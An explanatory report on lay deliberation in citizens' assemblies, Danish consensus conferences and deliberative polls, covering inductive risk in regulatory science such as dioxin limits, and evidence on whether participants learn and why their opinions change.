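# Lay deliberation on complex technical value questions: the evidence from citizens' assemblies, consensus conferences and deliberative polls

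## What are these methods, and what would count as an informed value judgment?

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment on it. Organisers choose the members wholly or partly by sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of filling public bodies by lottery. Since the 1970s, governments, parliaments and universities have convened mini-publics on hospital sites, city budgets, gene technology, nuclear power and abortion. Many of these questions mix technical fact with values. Engineers can estimate what a reactor will cost and how likely it is to fail, but they cannot calculate how much safety a country should buy, or at whose expense. Lay people who spend a few days on such a question may judge it well or badly, and it is not obvious how an outsider would tell the difference.

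### The four formats

The American Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament had set up, held the first consensus conference in 1987. It adapted the American technology assessment of the 1960s, in which only experts deliberated, by putting lay people on the panel. A year later the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling* (2009) explains that he objected to ordinary polls because respondents often give opinions on matters they have never considered. He wanted to know what the public would think if it were better informed. The citizens' assembly came last, in British Columbia in 2004, when the provincial government wanted people without party loyalties to design a new electoral system.

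The sizes and durations below are averages that Česnulaitytė calculated for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*.

| Format | Size | Meeting time | Selection | Who picks the witnesses | What the group produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Random invitations; in Denmark, organisers then choose among written applications | The panel has a large say | A joint report, by consensus |
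| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days in a row | Random sample of the public | The organisers | Individual survey answers before and after; no joint report |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Random invitations, then a lottery within demographic quotas | The organisers, often with an advisory group; members can ask for more | Detailed recommendations, by vote |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Random selection within demographic quotas | Mostly the organisers | Joint recommendations or a verdict |

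These averages come from 289 processes that took place between 1986 and 2019, only six of which were citizens' assemblies, all from Canada and Ireland. Česnulaitytė counted only events that a public authority had commissioned, which leaves out most deliberative polls, since academics ran those as experiments. The figure of 34 for juries combines two traditions. Crosby's original has 12 to 24 members who sit for three to six consecutive days, whereas Canadian and Australian organisers usually seat 36 to 45 people and spread the meetings over several weekends to give them time to learn. Many recent British "citizens' assemblies" are juries by this classification, so the number of days is a better guide than the name to how much study lies behind a verdict.

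### From invitation to decision

Before the members first meet, someone has to write the question, decide which options are open and commission the background material. These choices make up the framing. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, found that preparation took at least 12 weeks in about half of the processes for which the preparation time was known.

Organisers then invite a random sample of the population. In the "civic lottery" developed by the Canadian firm MASS LBP, they post 10,000 to 20,000 letters, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, with quotas for age, sex, education and similar traits so that the final group resembles the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that fill such quotas while keeping volunteers' chances of a seat as equal as possible; organisers of at least 40 assemblies have used one of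 them. Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. If people who enjoy argument, or who already care about the subject, accept more often, they will still be over-represented within every age group. Deliberative pollsters try to reduce this self-selection by calling the same telephone numbers repeatedly and paying participants roughly 75 to 200 US dollars a day.

The members next receive a briefing and hear witnesses, who may be experts, advocates or people affected by the decision. In a deliberative poll, a panel of experts vets the briefing for balance. For a citizens' assembly, an independent group of researchers often gathers the evidence. In a consensus conference, the citizens define the questions and select the witnesses, which gives them more control than jurors or poll participants usually have, according to *Consensus Conference*, a method guide from the British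 participation charity Involve.

Small-group discussion follows the testimony or alternates with it. A trained facilitator normally sits with each group and encourages quieter members to speak. The German planning cell, which is similar to the citizens' jury, uses no facilitators. This saves money, but Česnulaitytė warns that confident people may then dominate.

The formats differ most in how participants give their final judgment. Members of a consensus conference write a text that all of them can accept, so researchers cannot tell from it whether everyone agreed or a few members gave in because they were tired. Assembly members usually vote, and a minority may publish its own report. Participants in a deliberative poll each fill in a private questionnaire before and after deliberating, which lets researchers trace who changed their mind and in which direction.

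### Why technical questions contain values

The main argument against leaving the facts to witnesses and the values to the panel concerns inductive risk. The philosopher Carl Hempel used this term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's job, requires ethical judgments. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. In Rudner's example, we would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects.

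A fuller example is setting a safety limit for dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants, which Douglas (2000) discussed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. In a typical study, toxicologists give three groups of 50 rats different doses for two years, leave a fourth group of 50 undosed, and count the tumours. Such a study cost about 3 million dollars when Douglas wrote. Undosed rats get cancer too, so the toxicologists need a rule for when a difference between groups is large enough to attribute to the chemical. Under the customary 5% rule, a harmless chemical will look harmful in about one comparison out of twenty.

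If they loosen the rule, more harmless doses will look harmful (false positives), regulators will set stricter limits than they need to, and industry will bear the cost. If they tighten it, more harmful doses will look harmless (false negatives), and the public's health will suffer. They can't reduce both errors within a given study. A larger study would help, but it would cost more.

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that regulators came to rely on. It used doses of 1, 10 and 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. A regulator who believes that dioxin is harmless below some threshold would start from the highest dose with no significant effect. If dioxin does cause cancer at 10 nanograms and the study misses it, the regulator will start from 10 instead of 1, and the "safe" dose will be at least ten times too high.

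Fifty rats per dose are also too few to reveal a weak effect. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, there would be a chance of about 60% that not one of the fifty got cancer from it. Yet the lifetime risk that US regulators then accepted for chemicals that damage DNA was one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. (Dioxins seem to promote cancer by another route, and toxicologists disagree about whether they have a threshold at all.)

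Even counting the tumours took judgment. Pathologists read the same liver slides from the Dow study in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different totals. The seven who read them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not readily agree, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation based on the new count.

More research would not clear all this up. Douglas (2009) points out in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that a definitive test of whether a pollutant causes cancer in humans would require confining many people for years and feeding them measured doses.

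Critics of Rudner reply that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave it to others to act. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing, since a person can be 80% confident of something without first deciding that the evidence for "80%" is sufficient. Douglas has a better answer. Scientists take inductive risks long before they report anything, when they choose a method or classify a doubtful slide, and the probability that reaches a minister already depends on those choices.

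In a review of Douglas's book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Fagan finds her argument persuasive for environmental risk but doubts that it holds for all of science. Fagan also says that better evidence leaves less uncertainty to manage with values, so one could draw the opposite conclusion and try to keep the role of values as small as possible.

A lay panel has a role on either view. If scientists can confine themselves to probabilities, someone else must decide how much risk is tolerable, and a panel could do that. If Douglas is right, the panel should also ask its witnesses how they handled doubtful cases and which error they were more anxious to avoid. Even then, values may affect how much evidence people demand before they act, but they cannot replace the evidence, and a panel that rejects a finding because its consequences are unwelcome has made a mistake.

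The quality of lay judgment now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Some propose that AI systems leave value questions open and put them to people as they arise, rather than having their objectives fixed in advance. This works only if people, with time and help, can judge such questions well. Kyi and colleagues mention early trials called "alignment assemblies", which organisers ran with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and whose members discussed what the public wants from AI.

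### Four tests

An informed value judgment is a judgment about what should be done that rests on an adequate understanding of the options and follows from the person's own values. Researchers have no authoritative answers against which to check a panel's verdict, but they can examine how the panel reached it, and four tests seem reasonable.

Participants should understand what each option would probably do and where the experts are unsure. On the dioxin limit, a member who takes "no significant effect in fifty rats" to mean "safe" has not understood the choice. Quiz questions before and after the event can detect such misunderstandings, provided that they deal with the decision and not with incidental facts.

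Participants' conclusions should follow from their own values. Someone who believes that public health outweighs almost any cost to industry, and then votes for the laxer limit, has probably made a mistake in their reasoning. To detect this, researchers have to ask about values and policies separately and check whether the answers are consistent. But a questionnaire can't easily distinguish people who legitimately revise their values as they listen from people who adjust their values to suit a conclusion they have already reached.

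Organisers, witnesses and dominant speakers should also not simply lead participants to their conclusions. Testimony is supposed to change minds, but the question is whether the same people would have concluded otherwise with different but equally competent witnesses, a differently worded question or a less forceful neighbour at the table. The presence of an audience may also influence them. Participedia reports that the political scientist Everett Ladd suspected deliberative polls of suffering from the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they are being studied.

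Finally, similar groups should reach similar judgments under similar conditions. Otherwise, the verdict depends on who happened to be selected. Chance has a considerable effect in small panels, and Involve concedes that a consensus conference is too small to be a statistically representative sample. If 60% of a population would favour a strict limit after deliberating, a purely random panel of 15 would still produce a majority against it about one time in five, and a panel of 99 about one time in fifty. These figures assume that members judge independently, which they don't after four days of talking to each other. Agreement between panels is weak evidence on its own, since two groups with the same slanted briefing would also agree. Panels from countries with different values may reasonably disagree.

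Organisers often report how satisfied participants were and how the recommendations affected policy. Neither shows that the participants' judgments met any of the four tests. A participant can enjoy the event, think it fair and still be misinformed. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. After three days they recommended resuming construction, and the government did so. This is good evidence that the government took the panel seriously, but it does not show that the participants understood the options or that another 471 citizens would have agreed. Participedia's entry on the Danish model distinguishes between evaluating a conference's internal quality, such as the choice of experts and the moderation, and evaluating its external effects on policy makers and public debate. The two can differ, for example when an authority adopts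 a recommendation because it already wanted that policy.

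## What did Danish lay panels do with expert testimony?

Between 1987 and 2002 the Danish Board of Technology held 22 consensus conferences, on subjects including food irradiation, infertility, road pricing and fishing. At each one, about fifteen lay people questioned experts in public and then wrote a report in private. The Board published the report together with the experts' papers, so outsiders can compare what a panel heard with what it concluded, but it is much harder to find out how the members reached those conclusions.

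### From a medical panel to a lay one

The Board borrowed the format from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health had held public conferences at which a panel heard evidence on a treatment and wrote a statement about it, and the Danish Medical Research Council copied them in 1983. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes a Danish questioning panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives. The panel listened to about 15 papers on the first day, questioned the experts for three or four hours the next morning, and wrote its statement that afternoon, evening and night. On the third morning the experts could correct factual errors in the statement but change nothing else.

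At the first conference, on the early detection of breast cancer, the expert witnesses favoured mammography screening for women in general, but the panel found no evidence that screening worked and declined to recommend it. Denmark had still not introduced it when Jorgensen wrote, although Sweden had. Many of the panel's members were doctors or academics, so its disagreement with the experts is weak evidence about lay people.

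Parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986, and a year later the Board tried the medical consensus conference format with ordinary citizens. It kept the three public days and added two preparatory weekends. The lay members wrote the questions and had a say in choosing the experts, tasks that a planning committee had handled in the medical version.

The Board describes the method as follows. It writes to, for example, 1,000 randomly selected adults and picks 14 of those who want to take part, with as much variety as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and region. Over the two weekends the members get to know each other, study the background material and write their questions. On the first public day, 12 to 15 experts answer these questions in prepared talks. The next morning the panel asks them to clarify or elaborate, and the audience may also ask questions. The panel then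 withdraws to write. It has a first draft late in the evening, which small groups polish, and the members look for wording they can all accept. On the last day they read their report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may clear up misunderstandings and correct errors of fact, but they have no say over the panel's opinions. The Board then sends the report to members of parliament.

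The panel's control over the testimony had limits. A planning committee of six to eight professionals approved the introductory text, which a science journalist often wrote, and drew up the list of experts from which the panel chose. Hamlett, in *Consensus Conferences*, says such a committee guarantees honesty because its members hold the full range of opinions on the technology. That is a reasonable safeguard against a slanted briefing, but it is less useful against an assumption that all the professionals share.

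### Three conferences on genes

The 1987 panel considered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animal gene technology in a research programme. Two years later, after a conference on food irradiation, Parliament adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* says both lay panels had advised against public funding, and calls the Danish conferences' effects on policy "unequivocal". That is too strong, because although Parliament did what the panels advised, it may already have favoured those decisions.

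A second panel, on genetically altered animals, met in September 1992. Its witnesses included interested parties such as Skovgaard (1992), who presented the economics and the international aspects on behalf of the Danish farmers' unions in *Consensus conference on technological animals 23-25 September 1992*. The panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer, according to Richard Sclove's essay for the Context Institute. Sclove, a political scientist, campaigned for consensus conferences in the United States.

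The technique is the same whether an animal is altered to meet a serious human need or to create a novel pet, and the animal may suffer as much in either case. The panel distinguished the two by purpose, holding that a serious need can justify altering an animal but the wish for a novel pet cannot. A geneticist could have told the members whether either project was feasible, but they had to decide for themselves whether it was worth doing, and their verdict was coherent. However, many people would probably make the same distinction without hearing any witnesses, so knowing what the testimony contributed would require the members' opinions from before the first weekend.

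In September 1995, the Danish Board of Technology held a consensus conference to find out whether lay people thought Denmark should allow gene therapy. Doctors had first tried it on humans in 1990, and the Board expected more than 100 trials in 1995 alone (*Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, 1995). The Board listed worries about safety, cost, whether future generations could inherit the changes, and how "repairs" to the body might alter people's view of themselves. The panel had 11 members, according to Participedia.

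The experts told the panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment, citing Danish patent practice. This was correct but incomplete. The European Patent Convention, to which Denmark belonged, excluded methods of treating the human body but expressly allowed patents on substances and products for use in those methods. In gene therapy, the product is most of the treatment, so a company that held the patents on a therapeutic gene and on the carrier that takes it into the cell could charge nearly as much as if it had patented the method. Members who relied only on the experts' answer could easily have concluded that patents did not affect the price.

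The procedure offered little protection against this kind of mistake. Experts checked the panel's facts on the last morning, but nobody checked what the experts had said, and experts will not correct an omission they all share. Lay people can compare witnesses who contradict each other, but when the witnesses agree, the panel has little basis for doubting them unless somebody has invited a person who knows better.

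### Environmental economics, 2003

In May 2003 the Board asked a panel to judge environmental economics, a method of analysis rather than a technology. Environmental economists put prices on things such as clean water and wildlife so that officials can weigh a policy's costs against its benefits. For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) watched the four-day conference from the audience, studied its documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator.

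An economist has to make value judgments before any such calculation can produce a number. One of them is the discount rate, the percentage by which the analyst marks down costs and benefits for each year that they lie in the future. If pollution will cause damage worth 1 million kroner in 100 years, that damage counts for about 52,000 kroner today at a rate of 3%, about 3,000 at 6%, and the full 1 million at zero. An official who would spend 40,000 kroner to prevent the damage at 3% would refuse at 6%, even though the scientists' forecast is the same.

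Another judgment is whose point of view matters. To price a lake, economists may ask people how much they would pay to keep it clean. Some people would pay very little themselves but still believe, as citizens, that the country has a duty to protect the lake, and the survey doesn't measure that belief.

In 2003, the lay panel's questions were not the main way such value commitments came to light, although admirers of consensus conferences like to think that lay people expose them by asking innocent questions. The panel had sorted its questions into scientific ones and a separate block on "ethics and culture". Economists largely answered the technical questions and left the ethical ones to other witnesses, which encouraged the idea that economists supply the facts and politicians add the values afterwards. The panel's questions therefore helped keep the values out of sight. The ethics specialists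 did little to expose them either. A speaker from a nature conservation group warned against turning nature into a commodity, and a member of the national ethics council spoke about rationality, but Blok thought economists could easily dismiss both as vague.

Two witnesses who understood the economists' techniques had far more success. One, an environmental sociologist with experience of willingness-to-pay surveys, proposed a discount rate of zero, knowing that this would wreck the economists' calculations. The economists had to defend their own rates, and the panel could hear that they did not agree on one. The other witness was a well-known natural scientist. The economists had described uncertainty mainly as a lack of data, and some blamed it on gaps in natural science. He talked instead about hazards that nobody has yet thought to look for, and recommended the precautionary principle,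 roughly that society should act against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete.

The panel's verdict was a qualified yes. It accepted environmental economics as a useful tool on certain conditions, which included the following:

- analysts should always state the major uncertainties in public;
- sociologists, psychologists, doctors and others should help to design and check the analyses;
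- politicians, not economists, should set the goals of environmental policy and should respect the precautionary principle.

The panel complained that willingness-to-pay studies treat people too much as consumers. It also noted that the economists disagreed about the discount rate, and wanted them to agree on one to prevent manipulation. An agreed rate would stop a ministry from choosing whichever rate gave the answer it wanted, but it would not settle how much people alive in a hundred years should count, and might even make that judgment easier to overlook.

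The panel understood the issue rather well. Its members grasped that a technical-looking parameter could decide the result, and they asked for safeguards that fit the problem. They also resisted the economists, who made up nine of the 19 experts and were the largest professional group.

It is much less clear whether the panel members reached their conclusions independently. Their report repeated some of the sociologist's points on ethics and on consumers and citizens almost word for word. Blok takes this as a sign of her credibility. The panel may have recognised the best argument it heard, or it may equally have adopted the words of the most effective performer. According to Blok's summary, the members asked for an agreed rate and did not adopt her rate of zero, which suggests some judgment of their own. But he also points out that the Board invited none of Denmark's several self-declared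 ecological economists, a separate school that treats the economy as part of nature and bound by its limits, so it is unknown whether hearing from one would have changed the panel's report.

The organisers' framing probably contributed to the "yes". Denmark's right-of-centre government came to power in 2001 with the slogan "more environment for money", and in 2002 it created an institute for cost-benefit analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician and well-known critic of environmentalists. The Board wanted to avoid a debate for or against the method, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its briefing assumed from the opening paragraphs that environmental economics would become more influential. Members could still have rejected the method outright, but doing so would have looked futile.

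The coordinator told Blok that by the end the panel had lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. In an informal survey afterwards, some of the economists said the same of the panel. Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the report, which the coordinator called unusual.

Blok's evidence has two weaknesses. He had no access to the panel's discussions, and no record of them exists, so he had to infer from the report which witnesses persuaded the members. He also concedes that he is not neutral about environmental economics and regards several of the panel's recommendations as reasonable. Someone sympathetic to the economists might instead say that two skilled critics won over an audience that could not check their claims.

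### What did the panels learn?

Most of the praise for the Danish panels comes from people who organised or promoted them. Klüver, who worked for the Board, called lay people open-minded, responsible and pragmatic in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), and thought they do as good a job as an ethicist could. Sclove found the European organisers he interviewed "tremendously enthusiastic" about the quality of the reports. These people read the reports closely and know the subject, so their opinion is some evidence of quality, but they were unlikely to say that their own method had failed.

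One study looked directly at panel members, a 1990 psychological survey by Rienecker and Erichsen of how a lay panel developed during a conference. They wrote it up as a working paper for the Board, and its results are hard to find.

Joss (1998) studied the conferences' influence in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and polled the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation can assist political decisions but cannot replace them. Hamlett reports that the Board's staff measured success by how often the rival sides in parliament cited the reports.

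The reports are the main evidence of learning. The 2003 report shows that by the end at least some members understood discounting well enough to write about it. It doesn't show how many did, or whether the others just trusted whoever wrote that part. A short quiz for each member, before the first weekend and after the last day, would have settled this.

### Small panels, volunteers and the pressure to agree

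Critics object that 14 people cannot represent a country. Sclove answers that the panels only advise, and that hearing from 15 ordinary citizens is better than hearing from none, which was the usual practice in technology policy. For important questions, he suggests using several panels or a larger one. His answer is a good argument for holding a conference, but it doesn't help a minister decide how far to rely on the result, because a second panel might have advised the opposite.

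The members were also volunteers. Sclove writes that in the early 1990s the Board advertised in newspapers and asked applicants for a letter about their background and their reasons for taking part. It later sent invitations to a random sample, but still chose from those who replied. The organisers respond that they balance the panel for age, education and so on, and exclude anyone with a special interest in the topic or prior knowledge of it. But the Board describes the members as sharing "a desire to probe the work of the experts". People with that desire may well be more sceptical of experts than other people are, so the panels may not show how lay people in general treat expert testimony.

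The most serious objection is to the consensus itself. Members write the report late into the night, so anyone who holds out keeps the others up, and the report does not show who gave way. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, describes the ideal as members reaching a shared understanding through deliberation, without voting or negotiating. Blok, however, assumes that the 2003 report was most probably a product of negotiation and compromise.

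The verdicts give some support to his view. The 1992 panel allowed some altered animals and rejected others. A 1999 panel on genetically modified food opposed a complete ban but asked for very strict regulation, according to Participedia. The 2003 panel said yes with conditions, and Blok notes that earlier conferences had produced similar answers. Perhaps careful people who study a technology usually reach a conditional yes. But it is also the answer a divided group can most easily sign, because it combines the approval supporters want with conditions for opponents. We cannot tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

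Hamlett argues that a trained facilitator can restrain domineering members and make sure that the group hears a wide range of arguments. Most studies that found distorted group reasoning, he says, looked at groups without a facilitator. His argument is plausible, but a facilitator helping the group finish a joint text may also add to the pressure to agree. Sclove replies that American juries regularly reach consensus on complex disputes, and that a report of reasoned disagreement would be just as valuable. The jury comparison is weak because jurors mostly choose between fixed verdicts, whereas a panel that drafts its own text can always agree on something vaguer. His second point is better, and it implies that consensus is not what makes the method useful.

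Blok goes further, suggesting that these events work best as "expert dissent conferences". He argues that agreement may be too ambitious a goal on bitterly contested subjects, and that the public gains more from seeing where the experts differ and why. The 2003 conference supports his view, since its most instructive moment was a quarrel among economists. However, his proposal addresses disagreement among witnesses, not among the lay members. To bring out the lay members' disagreements, the Board would have had to let them vote in private or publish minority statements.

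### After the state grant

On 15 November 2011 the government and five other parties agreed on how to distribute the 2012 research reserve and ended the Board's grant to free money for research. The grant for 2011 had been 10.5 million kroner, according to the bill that the Danish parliament later considered. The European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, EPTA (2011), protested in an open letter three days after the deal and credited the Board with a leading role in the field.

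The following February, the science minister introduced the bill to abolish the Board (Østergaard, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2012). In a written answer to the responsible Folketinget committee, he insisted that the decision was no criticism of the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). The committee praised the Board's independence and recommended the bill unchanged. So the closure is no evidence that the panels had performed badly, though it suggests that few politicians thought them indispensable.

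The Board continued as a private non-profit foundation from June 2012. The minister provided some starting capital but no regular grant, so the foundation had to compete for commissions. This affects how questions are framed, because the foundation needs a paying client for subjects the old Board could take up simply because it thought the public should discuss them. EPTA's *Denmark* records that the foundation merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X a year later.

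Denmark still holds lay panels. Under a parliamentary agreement of 2024, Democracy X and the firm We Do Democracy ran a panel project on the future of animal welfare from November 2025 to June 2026. According to EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare*, 36 citizens met for two full weekends and three online evenings. The panel was more than twice the size of the one that considered altered animals in 1992.

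## Do participants learn, and is learning what changes their minds?

Unlike the Danish reports, deliberative polls record each participant's answers before and after the event. Since 1994 researchers have used those answers to test whether participants learn and whether learning is what changes their minds. The first was fairly easy to establish, but researchers still disagree about the second.

### Manchester, 1994

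The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester from 15 to 17 April 1994 and dealt with rising crime in Britain. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 registered voters and invited them to spend a weekend on the subject. They offered £50, a good hotel and a chance to appear on television, and 301 people came. Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three questioning experts and two questioning members of parliament from the three main parties.

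Before and after, they judged eight statements true or false. Four concerned the legal system and four concerned British politics in general. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, counted "don't know" as a wrong answer and found these results for the legal statements:

| Statement | Correct answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| British courts may sentence a murderer to death | False | 85% | 80% |
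| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe | True | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community together | True | 20% | 58% |
| A jury can try a case in a local magistrates' court | False | 58% | 68% |

The average score on the legal statements rose from 53% to 71%, while the score on general politics did not improve. That is mildly reassuring, because people who had merely got used to the questionnaire would probably have done better on both halves.

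Opinions also changed. On 35 of 52 questions about crime, the average answer moved by more than chance would explain. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty barely changed, so participants did not become more lenient on every issue. But 42% of them gave a different answer to the death penalty question the second time, and the changes in the two directions cancelled out.

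### What a short quiz measures

Eight true-or-false statements are a crude test because a person who knows nothing can guess and be right half the time. If everyone who was unsure about the prison population had guessed, 80% correct answers on that question would mean that only 60% of people knew the answer.

The statements also had little to do with the consequences of the policies. None of the eight concerned the cost of a prison place or the effect of longer sentences on crime, which participants needed to know to choose sensibly. The one about the prison population could even mislead, because it refers to the total number of prisoners, and a populous country can have many prisoners without being unusually strict. A participant could answer it correctly and still mistake the figure for proof of strictness.

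It also matters which facts people learn. Participants improved most on two statements that both suggest Britain already punished heavily, and they then became less punitive. If they had instead learned how few burglaries end in a conviction, they might have scored just as well and become more punitive. A quiz can therefore show that people absorbed the facts they were given, but not that the organisers chose the right ones.

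After a weekend of deliberation on crime, one participant in five still did not correctly answer that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death, although all of them gave an opinion on whether to bring the death penalty back. The share of correct answers fell slightly, which may be chance, but one would have hoped for a rise.

A quiz can also miss understanding. Luskin and colleagues think that participants became more protective of suspects' rights partly because speakers asked them to imagine being wrongly accused by the police. A person could take that argument seriously and come to a better view without learning any new facts.

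### Why the polls need a control group

The Manchester poll had no control group, and opinions can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event. For example, a notorious crime may be in the news before the second survey. Many people answer survey questions without much thought and give a different answer a month later, so some of the 42% who changed their answer on the death penalty would have done so without attending. People who happen to choose an extreme answer the first time tend to choose a milder one the second. These effects also occur among people who don't attend, so researchers can estimate them by surveying a comparable group twice and subtracting that group's change from the participants' change.

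Subtracting the control group's change can make a large difference to the estimated effect. At the end of May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compared them with a separate control group of 729 people who did not take part. One question used a scale from 0 to 10, on which 10 meant doing everything possible against climate change even if that hurt the economy. Between April and August the participants' average rose by 0.45, from 5.87 to 6.32, while the control group's rose by 0.24, from 5.56 to 5.80. Subtraction leaves an effect of 0.21, less than half the participants' rise. Sanders's regression, which adjusts for people's starting views and backgrounds, estimates the effect at 0.37. On immigration the control group hardly moved,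 while participants became more favourable to immigrants, from 5.47 to 5.79.

Luskin and colleagues argue that nothing obvious in the news could have changed so many views in Manchester. They add that most of the changes at an American poll in 1996 held up in comparison with two groups of people who did not take part. This makes it likely that the Manchester changes were mostly real, though we cannot say how large they would be after subtracting any change among non-participants.

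Control groups do not remove self-selection. The people who went to Manchester already knew slightly more about law and politics than those who declined. The European participants were more interested in politics, better educated and more liberal on immigration than the control group. Sanders weighted his data to make the groups more alike, and the effects remained. But he concedes he could not test whether people willing to give up a weekend to discuss policy change their minds more readily.

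### What the discussion itself did in New Haven

Researchers can avoid self-selection bias by randomising participants after they have turned up. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues did this in March 2002 with 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and surrounding towns. They also wanted to separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the briefing and the weeks of reading and talking at home beforehand.

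The participants considered two local questions: whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger flights, and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses or each keep its own. The researchers randomly chose eight of the sixteen small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning while the other eight discussed tax sharing. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire, and in the afternoon the groups swapped subjects.

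By that midday questionnaire, the two halves had received the same invitation and briefing, and differed only in what they had just discussed. If the discussion changed minds, people who had spent the morning on tax sharing should have changed their views on it more than the others did.

The researchers scored opinions from −1 to 1. On tax sharing, a higher score means a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control. On the airport, it means a stronger preference for expanding flights over ending them. The table gives the changes from the first telephone interview to Saturday midday.

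| | Discussed tax sharing first (68 people) | Discussed the airport first (64 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on tax sharing | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Correct answers on tax sharing | +40 points | +6 points |
| Opinion on the airport | −0.085 | −0.168 |
| Correct answers on the airport | +9 points | +16 points |

On tax sharing, the discussion did nearly all the work. People who had talked about it moved a long way, and people who had only had the briefing and the weeks beforehand did not move at all. By Sunday, when the other half had caught up, the participants as a whole had gone from a slight preference for local control to a clear preference for sharing. (The morning's discussion had a much weaker effect on how they compared voluntary sharing with compulsory sharing, and chance could explain the difference between the halves.)

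The results for the airport were different. Support for expansion fell somewhat in both halves, and the difference between them was well within the range of chance. Neither half's views changed further after midday on Saturday. Most of this modest change had probably happened before participants arrived.

Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to familiarity. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper printed 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. On their account, people had already heard the arguments about the airport, so the weekend added less. This is plausible, but two issues are too few to establish it, and the issues differ in other ways. Tax sharing, for example, is more abstract and perhaps harder to form a view on alone.

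The New Haven quiz was more relevant to the decision than the Manchester one. Participants had to say whether keeping the airport at its existing level would need significant investment, and whether towns with the most valuable property tend to have the lowest tax rates (both are true). Learning the second fact gives someone a reason to support sharing tax revenue between towns. But the quiz had only two such questions on each issue.

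The experiment is good evidence that discussing tax sharing increased both knowledge of it and support for it, but it does not show that the knowledge produced the support. In the same session, participants heard facts and arguments, saw which experts seemed trustworthy and found out what their neighbours thought, and any of these could have changed their minds. Each session also combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and the design cannot separate their effects.

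### Is it the knowledge?

In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues tested whether the participants who knew most at the end had also changed their views most. They measured knowledge with seven of the eight statements, having dropped an ambiguous one. They estimated that a participant who began with the same view on punishment as the rest of his small group would move about 1% of the scale towards leniency if he got none of the seven right at the end, and about 9% if he got them all right. They found similar differences on police powers, suspects' rights and protecting one's own property. Knowledge made no difference to how much participants changed their views on the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools.

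The researchers used final knowledge scores rather than gains because someone who starts with all seven answers right cannot raise his score, however much he learns over the weekend, and well-informed people usually learn the most. But a final score includes everything a person knew before the first interview, so the result might mean only that knowledgeable people respond more to good arguments. Education usually goes with political knowledge, yet it did not predict who changed, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

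Sanders reached a much more negative conclusion from the European poll. He tested five explanations:

- the people who came were unusually ready to change their minds;
- they learned more about the issues, as measured by a six-question quiz;
- some small groups had better discussions than others, in the opinion of their own members;
- people conformed to the average view in their group;
- participants found the briefing papers, the experts, the politicians or informal conversations useful in clarifying their thoughts.

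After weighting for self-selection, he tested whether the other four mechanisms explained changes in eight attitudes, and none did. He found four significant effects, about as many as chance alone would produce among so many estimates. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of view, and the final knowledge scores that Luskin and colleagues prefer predicted them hardly any better.

Sanders suspects that the organisers may have influenced participants unintentionally. Liberal-minded academics usually run these events, and the participants in 2009 became greener, more liberal on immigration and more favourable to the European Union, even though the EU was not on the agenda. This is a reasonable worry, but he has no direct evidence for it. He proposes an experiment, which nobody has yet run, in which otherwise identical events differ in their general ethos.

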